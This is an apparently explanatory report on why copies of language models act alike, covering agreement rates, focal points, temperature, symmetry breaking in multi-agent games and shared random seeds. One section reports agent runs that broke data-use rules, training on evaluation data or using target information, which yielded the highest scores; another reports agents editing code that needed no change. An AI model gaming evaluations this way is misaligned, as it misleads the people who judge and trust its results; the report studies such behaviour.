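The actual figures are all far above those in the last column, which are calculated from the average success rates. So the pattern isn't limited to smaller models or to coding. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on nearly half of the tasks, which would almost never happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

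Chance affects some models' results much more than others'. In the test by Li and colleagues, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.9% every time, so its copies got mixed results on more than three quarters of the tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of software calls, found that counting a task only if all five attempts succeeded lowered the strongest models' scores by just 1.8 to 3.8 points, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's by 26.3 points.

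The type of task also matters, because even strong models can be inconsistent on hard ones. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks that go beyond fixing reported issues, models scored two to three times higher when they needed only one success in three attempts than when they needed three. On 17 scientific programming tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of succeeding all three times. Two of its copies would get the same result about 87% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent framework, that rate works out at about 86%.

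*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, reports an *intraclass correlation* of 0.45 for the leading GPT agent and 0.55 for the leading Claude agent. Here, this is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. DeepSWE's success rates imply a value between 0.50 and 0.67. The *Unsatz* figures come from only 20 tasks with three attempts each, and they are probably somewhat low because the noise in the tasks' data also changed between attempts.

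### Copies that make the same mistake

In Mehta's coding runs, all four models took quite different routes from one run to the next. GPT-5's command sequences, for example, had an average similarity of only 0.07, where identical sequences would score 1. Yet the models solved most tasks either in all five runs or in none. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and failed each time. If every attempt had succeeded with GPT-5's average probability of 44%, this would have happened on about three tasks.

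When a model failed like this, its five patches looked alike. Mehta divided the number of distinct pieces of code that two patches shared by the number that appeared in either one. The average was between 0.36 and 0.67, depending on the model, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 for patches from unrelated tasks. This comparison exaggerates the similarity, since any two patches for the same task probably deal with the same part of the program and use the same names. Mehta interprets the similarity as a sign that the model misreads the issue the same way each time and then writes roughly the same wrong fix.

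Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but all four models edited it in 60% to 90% of runs. Only GPT-5 left it alone often, in 40% of its runs. The copies wrote different things, but most of them made the same mistake of editing code that didn't need it.

This also limits the benefit of running several copies and taking a vote. In Mehta's experiment with document questions, a majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes the small gain to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a wrong answer, so its other runs often repeat the error instead of outvoting it.

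### When a few copies break the rules

When an inclination is weak, chance matters more, and a small minority of copies may do something the others don't. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, saw this when they gave agents a single task, improving a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. They combined three agent frameworks with two open models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times with the same instructions, data and budget.

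Every run delivered a program, but the quality varied. Each program was scored on the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The program the agents started with scored 0.715. The typical standard deviation among identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. Grading the programs only as pass or fail would have hidden most of this variation.

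Ten of the 312 runs also broke the rules on how to use the data. Some trained the program on a file meant only for evaluation, and others used information from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe what the code did and make no claim about intent. At this rate, a thousand copies would include about 32 that broke the rules, although the rate is an average over six combinations and may differ between them.

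Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. Someone who ran 312 copies and kept the highest-scoring program would have chosen one that broke the rules. It scored 0.829, while the best program that followed the rules scored 0.770. A single run would have had about a 3% chance of producing a program that broke the rules.

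## Sixteen models asked to match, or to avoid, their own copies

When several coding agents try to fix the same bug, they agree partly because only some patches pass the tests. But any city is a valid answer to "name a city", so if two copies both say Paris, the agreement comes from the model. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used twelve questions of this kind to measure how often copies give the same answer, and whether they can change how often they match when they have a reason to. Economists use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for a situation in which many people rely on the same or similar algorithms and so make the same choices.

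### The agreement rate

The team's measure is the agreement rate, here the probability that two copies give the same answer when someone asks them separately. If a model gives answer *i* with probability *p_i*, two copies both give that answer with probability *p_i* × *p_i*. Adding this up over all the possible answers gives

$$A = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose a model says Paris 50% of the time, Tokyo 30% and Kyoto 20%. Two copies will both say Paris 25% of the time, Tokyo 9% and Kyoto 4%, so their agreement rate is 38%. If the model named each city equally often, the rate would fall to one third, the lowest possible with three answers. With *n* answers the minimum is 1/*n*, which is 3.8% for letters of the alphabet and 8.3% for months.

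For two different models, the formula multiplies each answer's probability under one model by its probability under the other, then adds the products. If the second model outputs London 60% of the time, and Paris and Tokyo 20% each, the two models give the same answer with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 16%.

The agreement rate *A* also limits what share of a large group of copies will give the most common answer. That share is at least *A*, because no answer in the sum is more probable than the most common one. It is at most the square root of *A*, because the sum includes the square of that answer's probability. With an agreement rate of 0.38, the most common answer has a share between 38% and 62%.

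### Three sets of instructions

Each question asked for something such as a colour, a disease, a car manufacturer, a month or a positive number, and came in three versions. In the *picking* condition, the prompt only asked for a valid answer. In the *coordination* condition, it added that another language model was answering the same question and that there would be a reward only if both gave the same answer. In the *divergence* condition, the reward depended on giving different answers.

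Ballestero and colleagues sent every version of every question 50 times to each of 16 models, for a total of 28,800 responses. Each query had a fresh context, and each model ran at its default or recommended temperature, which was 1 for half of them and 0.5 for the rest. The models received no actual reward. For comparison, 301 people in the United States answered the same questions online, each under one of the three conditions. They earned a dollar for taking part and could win another dollar.

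| Agreement rate, average of 12 questions | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model, average of 16 models | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of Gemma3-27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
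| Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |

On average, the copies agreed more when trying to match than when trying to differ. They were much better than people at matching but much worse at differing. When trying to avoid each other, they still gave the same answer about seven times as often as people did. Their average agreement rate in that case was 27%. By the limits above, this means that among a thousand copies trying to differ, the largest group with the same answer would contain between 270 and 520 on average.

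The models varied a lot in how they responded to the instructions. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, hardly reacted to them. When told to differ from its copy, it still gave fewer than two different answers per question in 50 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 gave 19 different answers per question, and its agreement rate fell from 65% to 11%. OpenAI's o4-mini gave even more, nearly 24 per question, but still agreed with itself 14% of the time because it used some answers far more often than others. With 24 equally common answers, the rate would be about 4%.

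Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models matched their copies less often when matching was rewarded than when they were just answering. The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. The coordination and divergence prompts told the model to think thoroughly before answering, and the picking prompt didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out its reasoning in those two conditions but not in the picking condition, and reasoning adds random draws that can lead copies to different answers. The differences between picking and the other conditions therefore don't come only from the incentives. Coordination and divergence used nearly identical prompts, so comparing those two shows the effect of the incentives more clearly.

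The comparison with people also needs some care, because the human answers in each condition came from about a hundred different people, while a model's 50 answers all came from the same weights. Pairs of different models are a closer equivalent to pairs of people, and the gap is smaller for them. They still agreed more than twice as often as people did, both when just answering (37% against 14%) and when trying to differ (9% against 4%).

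Naming a city is also very different from making a consequential decision. The model has no particular reason to prefer one city, so its habits determine the answer. A copy deciding whether to delete a file or approve a payment has reasons for and against, which could make copies agree more or less than they do here. Deployed copies also usually have different contexts, whereas every copy in this experiment read the same prompt. The exact percentages probably don't apply to consequential decisions.

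### Focal points

Two people who can't communicate can often still make the same choice if one option stands out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in 1960, and such options are now called *focal points*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Just 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

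The models in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues did something similar. When they were simply asked to pick a positive number, 37% of the answers from all 16 models were 7 and only 6% were 1. When they were rewarded for matching, 79% were 1. When they picked a letter, the share of answers that were E, the most common letter in English text, rose from 8% to 50%. So the copies switched to obvious options that another model would also be likely to pick, rather than repeating their usual answers and happening to match.

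The same kind of reasoning fails when copies need to differ. The team had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the written reasoning. In the divergence condition, most of it was about choosing something obscure or avoiding obscure options that the other player might choose. This sensible approach was 68 percentage points more common than in the picking condition, but agreement fell by only 31 points, because copies that look for an obscure answer tend to find the same one. Q made up a third of the letters the models chose, while no letter made up more than 7.3% of the human answers. Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up a sixth of the cities they chose.

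*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes two ways to coordinate without communicating. The first relies on one option being more noticeable than the rest. The second works if each agent knows that the other reasons exactly as it does, so it can predict the other's choice from its own. This is ideal for two copies that want to match, but it doesn't help them differ, since each can predict that the other will make the same choice. Any fixed rule gives both copies the same answer, so to differ they need either chance or some difference between them. Identical agents that have to divide up tasks face the same problem.

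But models don't always find the same focal point. Aharon and colleagues gave several models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main comparison, they pooled the answers of seven open models. The models agreed with each other more than people did when asked just to pick an answer, but when the aim was to match, people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. People often relied on what was familiar or meaningful locally, while the models tended to choose options that were central in some way, such as the middle of a range. When the prompt asked the models to choose as someone from Nottingham would, they matched each other at least as well as people did.

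More reasoning didn't help. When Aharon and colleagues varied how long OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B reasoned before answering, it often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then just took the first option on the list. Two copies that do this will match if they see the options in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled the options, so the copies could choose differently. Deployed copies could also choose differently when their contexts present the same choice in different ways.

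### The same idea fifty times

A model's longer answers also resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. The requests were based on what real users had asked a chatbot. The researchers compared the answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two texts' lists point in exactly the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

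A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret on its own. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, and describe this as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more alike than that, since they share a topic and usually a format. They looked for pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

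Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues never asked people the same questions. In one of the original paper's best-known examples, models asked for a metaphor about time keep comparing it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and might make it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small test with human writers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, so they didn't use them as a baseline. The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues avoids both problems because it counts exact matches and includes people, although its answers are only a word or two long.

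Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, so two of these answers drawn at random would both use a river about 72% of the time. Across the full set, the models occasionally used other metaphors, including sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers.

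This concentration is why copies that draw separately still agree so often. Much of it seems to come from *post-training*, the later stages of training that turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared a base model, before those stages, with a version trained further on examples of reasoning. The further-trained version's outputs were 62% less diverse in meaning, also measured with embeddings. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, with a somewhat looser top-p limit, reduced its diversity by only 11%.

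### Raising and lowering the temperature

If copies agree because their distribution is too concentrated, a higher temperature should help them differ. Ballestero and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment at the lowest and highest temperatures each model allows. They could use only ten of the 16 models. Some of the others wrote unintelligible text at an extreme setting or didn't allow such a setting, and one was no longer available.

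Agreement rose by a statistically significant amount in all three conditions at the lowest temperature. It fell in all three at the highest, but none of those decreases was significant, so they could have been due to chance. With only ten models, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even at the highest temperature, the copies were still worse than people at differing and better at matching.

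The three-city example shows why lowering the temperature can have a much larger effect than raising it. The table covers a simplified case in which each city is a single token and the sampler discards all other answers.

| Temperature | Paris | Tokyo | Kyoto | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% | 35% |

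Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the agreement rate by 62 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the rate by only about three points, and no temperature could bring the rate below one third. If the sampler kept the rarer cities, a high temperature would make them more common and lower the rate further, but the output would be somewhat less coherent.

When copies strongly favour the same option, their agreement rate has more room to fall, but a higher temperature may not be enough to move them off that option. Two copies that both prefer one of two options by 5 logits still agree 86% of the time at a temperature of 2.

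A higher temperature can also change the text without changing the answer. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions numerically while adopting personas from different cultures. At higher temperatures, they broke the requested format more often and added unnecessary explanations, but their ratings mostly stayed the same. The exception was a Qwen model, whose ratings became noticeably more varied with at least one persona.

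Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2, combined with *min-p sampling*, which discards more of the unlikely tokens when the model is confident. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that min-p was a poor choice for this test, since the human ratings collected by its inventors don't show that it increases diversity. They got better results by rewording the request. For example, one prompt asked the model to consider which metaphor most language models would write and then do something different. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't increase significantly.

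### Other ways to make copies differ

Ballestero and colleagues tried several other changes, and some worked much better than changing the temperature. The table shows how they affected agreement when the copies were meant to differ. The sets of models varied slightly between tests, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| Change | Agreement rate when trying to differ |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
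| Highest temperature | Lower, but not significantly |
| Telling each copy that it faces an identical copy | 2 points lower on average, not significant |
| A different persona for each copy | Lower, but still well above people |
| Both copies list many answers, then pick one at random | 12% |
| Two different models | 9% |
| One copy lists answers and picks at random, the other answers as usual | 4% |
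| *Two people, for comparison* | *4%* |

In the main experiment, the prompt described the other player only as a language model. Telling the models that the other player was an identical copy made them write more about choosing at random, but barely changed their answers on average. However, models without built-in reasoning got significantly better at choosing different answers from their copies. The reasoning models were already better at this.

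The team based the personas on the age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation of 50 of the human participants, and told each copy to answer as one of them. This made the copies behave a little more like people, but they were still significantly worse than people at differing. Across all pairs, including pairs of different models, personas didn't help with differing and made matching harder. A persona such as a 31-year-old teacher changes the context but has little bearing on which letter or month to choose.

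Asking for a list worked better. The models could usually name close to a hundred valid cities or diseases, so they weren't repeating themselves for lack of alternatives. The team then showed each model its own list and asked it to pick one item, giving each an equal chance. This brought agreement down to 12%, less than half the usual rate. Choosing evenly from identical, full lists would have given about 1.8%, so the models still favored some items despite the instruction.

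The 4% in the table comes from pairing a copy that chose from its list with one that answered the ordinary divergence prompt. Because the two copies follow different procedures, they no longer tend towards the same obscure answers. This accounts for part of the improvement, and better randomization accounts for the rest.

The language a model reasons in also affects how diverse its answers are. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models reasoning in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 gave answers about as diverse as those from English reasoning at a temperature of 2.

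Using different models cut the rate from 27% to 9%, since models differ in which answers they give most often. Pairs that often gave the same answers when just picking also tended to collide more when asked to differ.

Models from different companies don't necessarily behave independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in pairs on ten sets of test questions. They scored each pair on how often both models gave the same wrong answer, with zero meaning no more often than expected by chance. They then looked for something in the models' other writing that would predict this score.

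Differences in meaning didn't predict shared errors. The pairs whose answers to open-ended requests were most alike in meaning scored 0.141 for shared errors, and the least alike scored 0.139. A measure based on file compression predicted them better. A compression program can store two texts together in less space if they contain similar sequences of characters, so the saving indicates how similar the texts are. Tieman and Markou adjusted this for how often each character appears. The most similar pairs by this measure scored 0.167, and the least similar scored 0.086. Even these least similar pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

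## Identical agents that must divide up the work

Agents that share a job face the same problem as two copies trying to name different cities, but with greater consequences. If ten copies of a coding agent all choose the same bug to fix, nine of them waste their effort. They need *symmetry breaking*, in which identical agents in identical situations come to take different actions or roles. Randomness usually makes it harder for copies to act together, but here it can help them divide the work.

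### A game that pays only if the players differ

Two players choose left or right at the same time, without talking, and win only if their choices differ. Researchers call this the XOR game, after a logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

If both players are copies of one model with the same context and neither uses chance, they make the same choice and lose. They also lose every later round, because both see the same result and respond in the same way. If each copy flips its own fair coin in each round, they differ half the time, so the chance of at least one win in *t* rounds is 1 − (1/2)^*t*.

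A single coin that both copies can see doesn't help by itself, because both apply the same rule to the result and so take the same action. If the copies have distinct names, they can succeed without a coin by following a fixed rule that A goes left and B goes right. Adding a shared coin, with the copies swapping sides on tails, only varies who gets which side.

| What the copies have | Chance of a win in one round | At least one win in three rounds | At least one win in ten rounds |
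|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A shared coin, no names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A private fair coin each | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| A shared coin and distinct names | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling at *T* = 1, with a 5-logit preference for left | 1.3% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Sampling at *T* = 2, with the same preference | 14% | 36% | 78% |

The last two rows assume that the preference stays the same from round to round. The chance of a win is one minus the agreement rate, so whatever makes copies more likely to agree on open questions also makes them more likely to lose this game.

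More players make it harder. If *n* players each choose one of *n* targets at random, there are *n^n* equally likely combinations, and in *n*! of them everyone has a different target. The chance that nobody collides is therefore

$$\frac{n!}{n^n}$$

If players choose at random among as many tasks as there are players, the chance that they all choose different tasks is 50% for two players, 22% for three, 4% for five and 0.04% for ten. Many real jobs don't require a perfect split, though. Ten agents choosing at random among ten bugs would cover six or seven of them on average, whereas ten agents that all made the same choice would cover one.

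### Random numbers as temporary names

Copies can do better than silent coin flips if they announce their random numbers. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) work out how much better for agents that share one *policy*, the rule that turns an agent's observations into action probabilities. They define symmetry breaking as the ability of such agents to produce different action probabilities from observations that have the same structure. Because the agents share a policy, the difference has to come from something else inside each agent, such as a random number.

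Their proof covers players that always produce the same output when they have the same input and the same random bits. Each player draws *k* random bits and broadcasts them to the others. The best possible chance of winning the *n*-player game is then equal to the chance that all the strings differ:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{2^k}\right)$$

Two players who draw the same string collide because nothing distinguishes them. If all the strings differ, a fixed rule such as "the lowest number takes the first target" gives each player its own target. With one bit each, two players win half the time, no better than if they chose targets by coin flip without communicating. With ten bits each, two players win 99.9% of the time and five players win 99%.

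These announced numbers work where a shared coin fails, because each player knows which number is its own. The idea builds on older computer science. Patil and colleagues credit Dana Angluin with proving in 1980 that identical, anonymous processors can't break symmetry without chance.

Diamond Attention, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, uses the same procedure. Its agents are small networks that control players in simple games, so the results don't directly measure language models. At every step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 that the whole team can see, then ignores every teammate with a lower number. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the tasks, while the one with the lowest number also considers every teammate. The ranking changes at each step, so no agent has a permanent role.

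In the XOR game, agents trained with six standard methods never won when they took their most probable action. When they sampled, they won 50% of the time with two players and 22% with three, the same as choosing at random. Diamond Attention, which ranks agents using random numbers they can all compare, won every time in both versions. It lost this advantage when the researchers removed the ranking or replaced it with noise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

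The method has limits. A network trained with two players and three actions won none of its games when a third player joined, which is worse than choosing at random. With five players, training failed altogether.

Agents may not need the ranking if they already see different things. In a food-gathering game, where agents stood in different places and food kept reappearing at random, the network did about as well without the ranking. But in a simplified StarCraft battle larger than the one used in training, teams with the ranking won 49.7% of the time and teams without it never won. The ranking hurt in the original battle, where teams with it won 83% of the time and teams without it won every time.

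### Two copies and eight targets

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran a similar test with language models. In their environment, DivvyBench, two copies have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. The copies choose at the same time, can't communicate, and see the result of each step before the next. An episode succeeds only if they take all eight targets.

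In the *competitive* setting, a copy gets a ball only if the other copy doesn't reach for it. In the *cooperative* setting, the balls are heavy, so both copies must reach for the same one to take it. The *mixed* setting has four balls of each kind.

At temperature zero, the copies completed none of the competitive episodes in the tabletop version. Both reached for the same ball, saw that they had collided, and changed their choice in the same way, so they collided again. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the labels didn't assign balls to either copy.

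A higher temperature separates the copies on some steps, but not reliably. Two copies drawing from the same distribution over eight balls collide at least one time in eight, and the minimum rises as balls disappear. Even with perfectly even choices, the chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is

$$\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.27$$

This limit doesn't explain most of the failures. The ten-step budget allows six collisions, and copies that always chose at random among the remaining balls, with equal probability, would finish in time in about 98% of episodes. With identical prompts and a temperature of 1.0, the real copies finished in only 11.3%, even though the researchers had given them detailed advice on how to coordinate. The copies probably kept favouring the same few balls, or sometimes waited when they should have acted. Raising the temperature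 from 0.7 to 1.0 didn't help.

Sampling does harm when the copies have to make the same choice. If each copy has a 90% chance of reaching for the obvious ball on every step, both reach for it about 81% of the time, and their chance of lifting all eight heavy balls within ten steps is about 71%. Yuan, Fang and colleagues found that sampling lowered cooperative success under ordinary prompts. When the copies tried to predict each other, sampling did more damage at higher temperatures.

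The standard version of this method correctly predicted the other copy's choice more than 90% of the time when the copies had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up, which is when they needed the predictions more.

To fix this, the researchers add a set of instructions, also called Theory of Scene, to each copy's prompt. Each copy first works out whether the targets are already divided between the agents and whether each target needs one agent or all of them, then puts the targets in order. Both copies take the first heavy ball together, but they divide the light balls according to their labels. In one mixed episode with orange, purple, pink and brown light balls left, one copy took orange and the other took purple.

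The next table shows how often copies with these instructions succeeded in the competitive setting when the researchers changed only the copies' labels and the temperature.

| Temperature | No labels | "A0" and "A1" | "Leader" and "Follower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 | 11.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A one-bit label distinguishing the two agents helped far more than any temperature setting. The labels also needed instructions, since "Leader" and "Follower" did not help at temperature zero without them. In the cooperative setting, success stayed at 100% throughout because the instructions assigned both copies the same ball.

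Different contexts can also make copies diverge. In another test, the researchers showed the two copies the same targets in different orders. The results below are for a temperature of 0.7, with the "Leader" and "Follower" labels.

| Instructions and order of targets | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, same order | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predicting the other copy, same order | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
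| Theory of Scene, same order | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary reasoning, different orders | 92.0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Theory of Scene, different orders | 99.3% | 92.0% | 80.7% |

With ordinary reasoning, each copy tended to choose whatever stood out in its own list, so different lists helped the copies split up and almost completely prevented them from meeting. To a lesser degree, private randomness also helps copies divide up work and hinders them when they must all act the same way. Ballestero and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their naming questions.

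Theory of Scene's near-perfect scores are partly due to its instructions, which include a rule for each kind of target in DivvyBench. The main experiments used one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with its built-in reasoning turned off. Other models behaved differently under ordinary prompts. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 92.7% of competitive episodes and 83.3% of cooperative ones, while Gemma-4-26B succeeded in 48.7% and 100%.

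The number of agents can also change what a job requires. In one of the study's other tests, agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to that limit. Five agents can keep the lake full by taking 10 tons each, so they can all do the same thing. With a hundred agents, a fair share is half a ton, but the rules allow only whole tons. Half the agents must take one ton and the other half none, which identical agents can't arrange without chance or names.

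### Games that copies play well and badly

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* covers a wider range of games. It reports about 53,000 one-round games between copies of the same model. The copies had independent seeds, couldn't communicate, and were told in their prompts that the other players ran the same model.

The study compares the copies' combined payoff with that of a *Nash equilibrium* in which all players use the same strategy and none can gain by changing only its own. In the XOR game's equilibrium, each player flips a fair coin, and they win half the time. A score of 0 matches this benchmark, +1 is the best possible joint outcome and −1 is the worst. A score of −0.5 in the XOR game would mean that the copies differed only a quarter of the time.

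| Type of game | What the players need to do | Scores of the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt and public goods | All cooperate | 0.7 to 0.9 for the strongest two |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate, although each gains by defecting | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Chicken | Avoid both holding firm | Mostly near 0 |
| Anti-coordination | Choose different actions | Below −0.5 for several models |
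| Battle of the sexes | Match, although each prefers a different option | Mixed, as low as −0.88 |

Copies did well when the same action was right for both, but several models did much worse than coin flips when the copies had to act differently. Sampling didn't cause this, because each copy stated a probability for every action and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from those numbers. A copy could have matched the benchmark in a simple XOR game by answering "50% each", but these models strongly favoured one action.

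The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly every type of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. Copies with identical prompts couldn't score that high in the XOR game, where independent draws from one distribution win at most half the time, so something must have distinguished the copies. According to the paper's discussion, they had no player number, but in its description of the method they play as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts included those numbers, a capable model could have used them to tell the copies apart.

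Larger groups did worse. In games between teams of two or three agents, most of the open models scored below the benchmark once each agent had three actions to choose from. The study didn't test the hosted models in these games because of the cost.

### Models are poor at flipping coins

Private randomness helps only if the model can choose randomly with the intended probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another otherwise. In a fresh conversation each time, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter when the odds were uneven. When told to choose evenly, GPT-6 Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time. Two copies that did this would win the XOR game at most 27% of the time.

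Foster also varied the temperature for the three open models, and no setting produced the requested probabilities. Reasoning made the choices less random. Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning in a related game where the best strategy is to be unpredictable. In many replies, the model correctly calculated the ideal probability of each action and then argued for just one action.

Showing the models their earlier choices and telling them to choose evenly led five of the six to switch letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. This brings the totals close to half and half, but it would not help two copies trying to choose different letters. If they started with the same letter and both kept switching, they would make the same choice every time.

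An outside source of random numbers mostly solves this. Without one, the models missed the requested probabilities by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. With a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, the average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce. But models don't always use such a tool when it's optional. In the strategic game, Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when one prize was larger than the others.

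*String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes a method that needs no tool. The model writes a random-looking string as part of its reasoning, then uses a fixed rule to turn the string into an action. The paper reports that highly capable models choose actions with nearly the right probabilities, and that the strings become more random as the reasoning gets longer.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

A real project can randomize the assignment of work instead. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

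The agents struggled with the kernel because it was one enormous task. According to slides from UT Austin, every agent hit the same bug first, so having 16 of them didn't help. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agents also wrote different fixes for the same bug and overwrote each other's work. Differences in their wording had led to different patches, but the agents were still all working on the same problem.

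Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that could already build the kernel. GCC compiled a random selection of the kernel's files for each agent, and the new compiler compiled the rest. Different agents then met different errors, so they could work on separate bugs without agreeing on who would fix what.

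## Shared seeds: when two copies use the same random numbers

The copies in these games drew their random numbers separately, which gave them some chance of acting differently. Giving both copies the same seed shrinks or removes that chance. If they also have the same context, they would lose the XOR game every time, except when rounding differences led them to act differently.

Deployed copies rarely have the same context, though. When two copies read different prompts but use the same seed, how often they produce the same tokens depends on how much their probabilities differ and on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens.

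### Gumbel-max sampling

The sampler described earlier, which lays the tokens' probabilities end to end, uses one random number to choose each token. Much of the software that runs language models instead uses *Gumbel-max sampling*, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own random number. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, note that PyTorch, a library that many language models run on, samples this way by default. The method has four steps.

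1. Draw a random number *u_i* between 0 and 1 for every token *i*.
2. Turn each number into noise, *g_i* = −ln(−ln *u_i*). The noise follows a bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, and nearly always lies between −2 and 5.
3. Add each token's noise to its logit divided by the temperature.
4. Emit the token with the highest total.

For the earlier "The dog chased" example, at a temperature of 1, one set of random numbers works out like this.

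| | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Random number | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Noise | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| Total | 1.81 | **2.50** | 0.47 |

"Ball" wins because its lucky draw makes up for its lower logit. Over many draws, each token wins about as often as its probability predicts, because the method works like a race. Picking the highest total is the same as computing (−ln *u_i*) / *p_i* for each token and picking the lowest result. The number −ln *u_i* behaves like the time until a Geiger counter's next click, and dividing by *p_i* means that likelier tokens tend to click sooner. In such a race, a token's chance of finishing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are the probabilities, which add up to 1, so token *i* wins with probability *p_i*.

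### Two copies with the same noise

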